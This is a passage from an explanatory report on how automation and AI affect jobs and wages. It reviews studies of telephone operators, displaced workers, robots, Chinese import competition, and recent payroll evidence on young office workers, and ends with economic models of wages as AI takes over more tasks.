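Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, so the youngest women were somewhat worse off. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, although they could have missed a rise or fall of up to 10 percent.

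The reason the other jobs appeared is not obvious. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They suspect that lawyers and doctors had wanted such staff all along but had struggled to compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper calls can't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after installing the machines. Dialling also saved other businesses little time, less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

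This is compatible with the patent evidence that automating inventions bring no new job titles, because the patent researchers looked for new work in the automated occupation, while Feigenbaum and Gross looked at other occupations in the same town. A machine may create no new work for operators and still make it easier for a doctor to hire a typist.

Displaced workers can find new jobs only if employers can afford to hire them. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the local telephone exchange was automated. The shock was also small compared with the one obsoleting AI would cause. It removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and typing, another job open to them, was not being automated at the same time.

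### What a lost job costs

Studies of mass layoffs give a better measure of lost earnings, because they use tax and payroll records to track people from one employer to the next. Researchers compare each dismissed worker's earnings before and after the layoff with those of similar workers who stayed employed. They look at firms that shed a large part of their workforce at once. Firms often dismiss their least productive staff first, but dismissal is a weaker sign of low productivity when many people lose their jobs together.

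Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan established this approach in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using records from Pennsylvania. Workers who left struggling firms after years there lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings in the long term. Their earnings started to fall before they left, and losses were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) extended the work to the whole country, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covered men under 50 who had been in their job for at least three years, and added up their losses over the next 20 years, discounting later years by 5 percent a year. A man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when he lost his job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had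 earned $50,000 a year, these losses come to $70,000 and $140,000. The smaller loss is roughly equal to an 11 percent pay cut in each of the 20 years.

Most standard labour market models can't reproduce losses this large, because in them a dismissed worker soon finds a job much like the old one. Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) offers an explanation. Displaced workers get their hours back fairly quickly, but those who have to move to a less skilled occupation earn less for a long time. More people have to do this in a recession, because employers in skilled occupations become choosier about whom they hire.

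If this is right, losing a job to automation could be worse for a worker than an ordinary layoff. An accountant whose firm goes bankrupt can look for another accounting job, but if machines have taken over accounting, there may be no such jobs left.

The layoff studies can't confirm this, because they include job losses from every cause. They also concentrate on men with steady jobs, who had more to lose than most, and they measure losses against people who stayed employed. If AI lowered pay for everyone in an occupation, the comparison group's pay would fall too, and this method would understate the damage.

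### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Some zones had many workers in industries adopting robots, such as car making, and others had few. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

European results are milder. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied 17 countries and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2018) found that robots reduced factory employment in Germany but that jobs in business services made up for the loss. German factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, many in a different occupation at the same workplace, and the factories shrank by hiring fewer young people.

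Nearly the opposite happened to the telephone operators. The women already working as operators suffered, while later entrants found other work. This contrast suggests that who is harmed depends partly on whether employers dismiss people or stop hiring. Age doesn't always protect workers in Europe, however. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research by Anders Humlum that finds the harm from robots concentrated among older displaced workers.

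### Competition from China

Trade provides a larger test of what happens to displaced workers. China's share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007. In 2013, Autor, Dorn and Hanson showed that the losses from this competition stayed concentrated in the places that made the competing goods. Economists had expected the losses to be spread thinly as workers moved to other industries or regions.

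*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. It estimated each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the zone's mix of industries and the growth of those imports in each industry. Imports might also have grown because Americans were buying more of everything, so the study used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth due to China's own expansion.

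The exposed places lost manufacturing jobs and did not get them back. After 2010, though, they added more jobs in other sectors than they had lost in manufacturing. According to Autor and colleagues, the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs in the area. Former factory workers got very few of the new jobs. Many of these jobs were in restaurants, shops, schools and local medical services, which paid less than manufacturing for comparable workers. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid above average for comparable workers, compared with 39 percent of other workers.

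The former factory workers did not all stop working, but on average their earnings never fully recovered. They also stayed in the declining areas. *Places versus People* reports that import competition reduced movement both into and out of these areas until at least 2019, whereas standard models predict that people will leave. Much of the new service work seems to have been looking after local families and older residents who no longer worked.

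Arora re-examined the 2013 design linking manufacturing job losses to Chinese imports and found that manufacturing had been doing relatively well in the exposed places before the imports arrived. The original estimates understate the harm if that trend would have continued without the imports, and overstate it if the trend would have reversed anyway. With local conditions measured in 1975, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker was associated with about 0.36 fewer manufacturing jobs for every 100 working-age residents. But the data would no longer rule out zero effect if the later trend had differed between places by a little over half as much as the largest earlier difference. Arora did not test the 2025 findings on individual workers.

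The China and robot studies both compare places that were hit harder with places that were hit less, so they can't measure effects that are the same everywhere. Those include much of the productivity effect, since cheaper goods reach buyers across the country. The studies therefore can't show how many jobs the whole country gained or lost.

Imports resemble automation in that buyers get the same product with less local labour, and the loss falls on particular skills. But when a factory loses its customers to a foreign rival, its managers, cleaners and local suppliers lose their income too, whereas a factory that installs robots may sell more and keep most of these people. On this count, automation should do less harm to a town than imports. Countries can also sell to China, though, and Germany, which greatly increased its exports there, lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States.

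Obsoleting AI would also be worse than the China shock because it would affect more kinds of work. The shock hit manufacturing, which employed about 14 percent of private-sector workers in 2000, but spared most other work. Young people in exposed towns could still become teachers or office managers. Obsoleting AI would compete for many of those jobs too.

### What "reabsorbed" means

Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs, and its factory lays off 100 people. Twenty years later it has 1,100 adults and 720 jobs. The share of adults in work has fallen from 70 percent to about 65 percent, even though the number of jobs has more than recovered. Perhaps half of the 100 took service jobs at lower pay and the other half never worked again. Newcomers hold the rest of the new jobs.

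Newcomers find it easier to adjust because they have less to lose. A 17-year-old can train as a nurse instead of a machinist and has four decades to benefit from the choice. A 50-year-old machinist would have to give up skills that took years to learn, with perhaps 15 working years left to benefit from retraining. Moving to a better labour market may also mean selling a house in a town where few people want to buy.

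Economists who say that a labour market reabsorbed its workers may mean only that employment returned to its old level. The typists hired after telephone exchanges were automated were mostly women who had never been operators, so their hiring is evidence about the next generation's chances. How the operators themselves fared depends on whether they found work again, how long that took and what the new job paid.

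The speed of change affects both groups. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that American workers had time to adjust to about two thirds of the shifts in demand that automation caused over the past four decades, mainly because those shifts were gradual. In a simulation where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, workers at first adjust to less than a third of the shifts, and adjusting to another third takes two more decades. These figures come from a model and depend on how readily people change occupations. The paper finds that automation and AI both tend to affect related occupations together, which leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. For instance, AI might already be doing the payroll work that a displaced bookkeeper would look for.

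## Has AI begun to lower the demand for mental work?

AI may have begun to lower the demand for people in their early twenties seeking office jobs. Employers are hiring fewer of them in the occupations where AI can do the most, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Employment among older workers showed little sign of falling by late 2026, and the evidence on their pay is mixed.

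The American job market as a whole was healthy. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and in September the labour economist Guy Berger called layoffs "really low" in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026). But white-collar work has lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose researchers put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. They think employers mostly slowed hiring instead of dismissing people. That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides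 AI.

### Two ways to measure exposure

Payroll records don't show which work AI has taken over, so economists score occupations by their exposure to AI and compare those with high scores to those with low scores. Most build their scores from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 20 to 30 tasks for each of about 830 occupations.

Some scores rate what AI could do. The most widely used one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024), which judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if the model would also need special software. In the hypothetical tax office, the accountants would score 0.5 if a chatbot alone could halve the time for four of their ten tasks and could do the same for two more with special software.

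Other scores are based on actual use of AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by the O*NET task they concern and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. It also estimates how often users hand a task over to Claude or work through it with Claude.

Ratings of what AI could do and logs of how people use it give different answers. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report an average score of 0.33 on Eloundou's measure, which rates potential, and 0.17 on Anthropic's, which is based on usage. Eloundou's measure has a correlation of 0.65 with Anthropic's and 0.87 with another measure of potential. Ratings of potential ignore what AI costs to run. Usage logs from one company miss everybody who uses a competitor's AI, and they tend to put too much under generic activities such as editing and programming. Researchers studying the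 same labour market can therefore classify different occupations as exposed. Studies based on exposure have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes as unsurprising.

A high score also doesn't predict whether workers will gain or lose, because that depends on how much extra business comes in, as in the tax office.

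### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by Eloundou's scores, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment in each age group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

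By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and risen about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4 percent, against 6 percent for all occupations. In the main sample, 26- to 30-year-olds were about 7 percentage points behind in the most exposed fifth, but they had no significant gap in a version of the sample that goes back to 2018.

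The gap among the youngest workers came from hiring. They became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's index to separate occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude from those where they work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second, with small gains for workers over 40. The researchers suspect that AI substitutes better for textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, than for knowledge gained through practice, which they lack. Their direct test of this is weak, because although young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, the pattern is no longer statistically significant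 once they account for how many workers have degrees.

Pay hardly changed. People of all ages who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller raises in jobs exposed to AI, and young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. These figures cover only base pay, not bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is highest.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

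Any of three developments could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations, even without AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

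Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in the sample that goes back to 2018:

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
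| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on office jobs. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

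The gap remains largely intact outside the technology industry, which suggests that the tax change and cutbacks at technology companies are not its main cause. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by about November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, when a return to normal should already have ended.

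Education is harder to adjust for. Graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in each of the least exposed fifth of occupations, so comparing exposed with unexposed work partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. The pandemic disrupted schooling, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. But if AI replaces what colleges teach, this adjustment also removes some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a plausible range, which seems fair.

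Another reason for caution is that the paper's estimates that allow for changes at each firm have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the new version, and say the estimates still point the same way. Earlier versions led with these estimates, but the new one leads with the simpler comparison.

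### National figures

In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP payroll records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. The 19 percent shortfall therefore can't be applied to the whole country, but young people's employment in exposed jobs does seem to have lagged at banks, consultancies and media companies.

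The Budget Lab at Yale University looks at all workers together. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's first analysis measured how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. The lab's update of October 14, 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide job losses. Slower hiring of people in their early twenties would hardly change the mix of occupations among all workers.

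Evidence on new graduates is harder to reconcile. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower at first. But in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. They got the same result after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

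Part of the explanation may be that a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop doesn't count as unemployed. The Census Bureau paper attributes some of the lost earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. It also singles out the most exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, which could hide a loss in a few subjects. When Fairlie and Wu compared occupations, they found some link between unemployment and remote work.

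### Workplaces that use AI in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether their employers used AI, which exposure scores can't show. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of jobs, hours and earnings.

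Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had already used one at work, and 7 percent used one every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one, 28 percent used one every day, and 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

None of this had measurably affected average earnings or hours by December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, even among daily users. Most people who saved time used it for other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written, which is a small example of the new-task effect. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users reported new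 tasks.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This finding is the best evidence against the idea that firms simply replaced junior staff with AI.

The Danish evidence doesn't rule out other ways AI could have reduced hiring. An employer might put off recruiting graduates because it expects AI to do their work in two years, even if nobody there uses it yet. A firm that uses AI might need fewer people for each client but take clients from firms that don't, so its total employment stays about the same. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American payroll data, when AI was much less capable of working by itself.

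ADP's data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make the same comparison between firms. But they found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may differ from the others in many ways besides AI use.

### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs?

Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported a different result, that AI lets people keep their jobs but lowers their pay. The result comes from the July 2026 study by Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Apollo's business depends on where the economy is going, so it is worth checking the finding against academic work.

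Edlich and Slok used official wage statistics for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed to AI if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index, which put 5.8 million workers, or 3.7 percent of the labour force, in that group. From 2023 on, real wages in these occupations, relative to other occupations, were about 6.7 percent lower than their earlier pattern would suggest. This is a gap in the level of pay, not in its yearly growth, although the paper calls it slower wage growth. The estimated loss was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss.

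Edlich and Slok did not detect job losses overall, but that does not show that there were none. They estimate that employment fell by about 6 percent, nearly the same as their estimate for pay, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of 11 percent. They also found large, statistically significant falls in employment in service occupations and in the second-lowest quarter by pay.

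The pandemic could also explain some of the lower pay. Wages in restaurants and warehouses rose quickly when employers there couldn't find staff, so low-paid office work would look worse by comparison even without AI. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the economic recovery from the pandemic may have affected their results.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides academic support from knowledge-intensive industries. By 2025, the median hourly wage in an occupation at the 90th percentile of the exposure ranking had fallen 4.9 percent relative to one at the 10th percentile, but the researchers detected no change in employment. They compared occupations within the same industry and allowed for remote work, so neither a downturn in one industry nor the spread of working from home explains the difference.

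That result uses the same government wage statistics as Apollo's, so it is not fully independent. Azar and colleagues also used online job advertisements and professional profiles. In these data, advertised pay fell 8.7 percent and starting pay fell 10.8 percent by 2026. Junior positions lost the most, including those held by people over 40. Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move straight to another job, which suggests they had fewer good offers.

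Other evidence conflicts with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Their figures come from payrolls, while the starting pay in Azar and colleagues' data is partly an estimate based on job title, location and seniority. Slides by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues in *Labor, Despite AI* report that exposed workers gained on average compared with others, particularly where firms did their own AI research. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) also found slightly higher wages in exposed jobs in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*. But their results mainly show that well-paid, highly educated people encounter AI more often, which is weak evidence of whether AI has changed their pay.

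Lower pay is therefore less well established than slower hiring of young people. The economist Jed Kolko reviewed the evidence in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* in March 2026 and called it inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Given the newer payroll and graduate data, harm to young office workers looks more likely than it did then, but the data don't prove that AI is the cause.

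### AI that does everything

Like the research on robots and Chinese imports, nearly all these studies compare more affected workers with less affected ones, so they would miss a fall in pay that hit everybody equally. Obsoleting AI would leave no unexposed mental work to compare against. Researchers might still be able to use physical work, but displaced office workers would compete for those jobs and could push pay down there too, so the comparison would understate the fall in pay for mental work.

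The data also cover only AI that still depends on human workers. Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, perhaps because they have knowledge that current models lack. Obsoleting AI would by definition be able to do that work too, so their continued employment is not very reassuring. Similarly, the number of handloom weavers kept growing in the power loom's early years.

The monthly payroll figures can give warning. If AI is causing the gap and is learning to do the work of more experienced people, the gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties. If it stays among the youngest workers or closes, explanations such as disrupted schooling will look more plausible.

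## What happens to wages as AI takes over more of the tasks?

In the leading economic models, average wages can rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks. After that they may keep rising, level off or collapse, depending mainly on what work is left for people and how quickly the economy builds more machines.

### The argument from history

Many economists expect wages to hold up because they always have in the long run. The argument runs as follows:

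1. Every earlier wave of automation left tasks that people did better than machines, or created new ones.
2. AI will do the same.
3. There will be enough of this work to keep up the demand for labour.
4. Therefore wages will hold up.

The record supports the claim about earlier machines, although British wages took decades to catch up with output and the handloom weavers' pay never recovered. It supports the claim about AI only if we have reason to think AI is like those machines.

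Unlimited demand creates jobs only if it takes people to satisfy it, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did almost nothing for horses. Some people argue that cheaper production will keep creating work because demand has no limit. Economists call the opposing belief, that there is a fixed amount of work, the "lump of labor fallacy".

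Another reason is that new kinds of work keep appearing, and nobody can list them in advance. Korinek and Suh (2024) reply in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs are new combinations of old mental operations. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, which consists of deciding what result you want, drafting a request, reading and judging the output, and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots existed. A machine that had mastered these operations could therefore do a new job as soon as somebody thought of it.

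The reply assumes that the machine can also combine the operations. Korinek and Suh list keeping track of the whole plan as part of the work of teaching economics, and current AI is much less dependable at long, open-ended work than at short tasks with checkable answers. Obsoleting AI would have this ability by definition. The argument from history is therefore fairly strong for AI as it was in 2026 but weak for obsoleting AI.

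### Leontief's horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought history was no longer a reliable guide. Like Wiener, he argued in 1982 that computers were replacing thinking instead of muscle (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming.

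Horses had also remained in demand through a great deal of new technology. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways spread across the country. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives similar examples from England. A horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport meant more cargo, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. There were 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

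The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's work. By 1960 the United States had only three million horses.

Comparative advantage did not save horses from being replaced by tractors. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul one ton for five miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul one ton for 50 miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul a ton ten miles and the horse only five, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul a ton ten miles further. But if that haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but this only slowed the horses' decline.

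Leontief's warning looked wrong for decades. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that since. But like the failure of Wiener's forecast, this is evidence about machines much weaker than obsoleting AI.

A better objection is that people, unlike horses, own capital, vote and can revolt, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee note. Alaska's voters, for example, approved a fund that invests some of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes Leontief's joke that horses with a vote might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Owning capital protects far fewer people than voting does, since by one estimate the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014.

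Most of these differences protect people's incomes without raising what anyone will pay for their work. Alaskans get the dividend whether or not an employer wants them. People also spend money as customers, but that need not create work for humans, because machines can serve them. Wages would hold up better if enough customers insisted on being served by a person, or if voters reserved some jobs for people.

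### Why wages first rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh's model shows how far automation has to go before pay falls. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing power grows, an automation frontier moves up the ranking. People and machines can both do the tasks below the frontier, but only people can do the tasks above it.

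The tasks are complements, meaning that extra work on one is a poor replacement for missing work on another. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and that a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. Once machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those has 20 machines and each of the other 50 has two workers. The tasks with only two workers limit the whole economy's output, so an extra worker is worth a lot.

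The table gives results from Korinek and Suh's formula for this example, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 (any value below 1 makes the tasks complements). Output and wages are multiples of their levels before automation.

| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
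| 50 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90 | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | – | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Until AI has taken over about 70 tasks, the productivity effect is stronger than the displacement effect. Plentiful machines do more of the work, and people concentrate on the tasks that limit output. After that, the displacement effect is stronger because workers crowd into so few tasks that they are no longer scarce there.

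The wage is lowest when machines can do 91 of the 100 tasks and only humans can do the other nine. If all 100 workers stayed on those nine, each of those tasks would have more workers than an automated task has machines. Some workers therefore go back to tasks that machines can do, where no firm will pay a worker more than it pays for a machine. Since all workers in the model are interchangeable, this sets the wage for everyone, including those doing the nine human tasks.

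When this happens depends on the number of machines per worker. With one machine per worker, it happens when half the tasks are automated. Stronger complementarity does not change that point, but it makes wages fall more suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do more than 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

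### The race between automation and capital

Building more machines can reverse the fall in wages. If the example economy has automated 90 tasks and doubles its machines to 2,000, the wage rises from 1.2 to 3.9, because the ten human tasks again limit output. Automation also raises the return on machines, which encourages people to build more of them. Allen gave a similar explanation for the recovery of British wages after 1840.

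Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. In Korinek and Suh's calibrated model, capital can eventually grow by 18 percent a year, and wages keep rising in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than that. But capital can grow that fast only when machines do nearly all the work of producing more machines. Before then, its growth could easily fall behind the pace of automation.

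Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer makes workers scarce. The wage then falls to the cost of renting a machine to do the same work, no matter how much people save and invest.

Long-run wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think they may, because the human brain has finite computing power. If so, automation that keeps advancing will eventually cover even the hardest task, and wages will collapse. If there is no maximum, some work will always be left for people, but wages still collapse if very complex tasks are so rare that automation gets through them faster than capital grows.

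Obsoleting AI can by definition do even the hardest mental task, so no mental task is left that only people are able to do. An endless supply of work for people would have to come from physical tasks that machines can't do, or from tasks that society chooses not to give them.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. Each starts with 61 percent of tasks automated and a labour share of 66 percent.

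| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, forever | They keep rising, roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
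| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then the rest slowly and without end | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The model's parameters imply that the wage after the collapse is about 64 percent below the starting wage. Output in the AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18 percent a year, so the country becomes very rich while its workers become poorer. The 5- and 20-year dates are assumptions, taken from an estimate the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

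Small changes to the model can greatly change what happens to wages. If a tenth of income goes to resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages recover from a collapse and grow without limit. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but did not combine them in one model, so it remains unclear whether wages would rise or fall after full automation.

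They also tested what happens if a government slows automation to keep wages growing. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would start doing this in about year 14. Wages would then grow instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

These are also average wages. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in how complex a task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while workers whose tasks can all be done by machines earn only as much as a machine does.

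### If people keep the physical work

In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation leaves people no tasks of their own. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, Brookings, 2025) models AI that takes over only work people can do remotely. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and counts surgery and classroom teaching as physical because they have to be done in person. This scenario is close to obsoleting AI without capable robots.

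As AI takes over the intelligence sector, workers in that sector move into physical jobs, and the extra competition pushes pay down. But better plans and designs also make physical work more productive, which pushes pay up. That benefit has a limit if the two sectors are complements. A restaurant can improve its recipes, but it still needs cooks and a kitchen, so further improvements to the recipes eventually add little. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation".

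In the main simulation, AI computing capacity stays fixed while AI becomes able to do more tasks, and wages rise and then fall. If capacity instead doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. At this slower pace, however, wages do fall for a time if virtual products are good substitutes for physical ones, for example if people are happy to replace a live class with an online one.

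The rise and fall of wages in the main simulation is an illustration, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to produce it, and they acknowledge that both are hard to measure. One is the importance of the physical sector in total output. At their chosen value of 0.20, wages eventually fall steeply, but at 0.35 wages rise throughout.

In the model, people can also change sectors at no cost, but many American factory workers never fully recovered their earnings after Chinese competition. The model also assumes that physical work stays hard to automate. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, though the decline has slowed. If robots become good enough to do most physical jobs, Korinek and Suh's scenarios become more relevant.

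In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the intelligence sector's share of employment falls. That share may already be falling in the United States, where white-collar employment has shrunk since 2023 while other employment has grown. But white-collar work is not quite the same as the intelligence sector, and wages can still rise when the sector's share falls.

### A falling labour share with rising wages

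In the table of 100 tasks, the labour share falls at every step, even those where wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that rich countries are still at the stage where wages rise.

The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so pay can rise while the share falls, as happened in the tax office. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages.

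They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the United States and the 11 other industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise wages by about 2.4 percent, and the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

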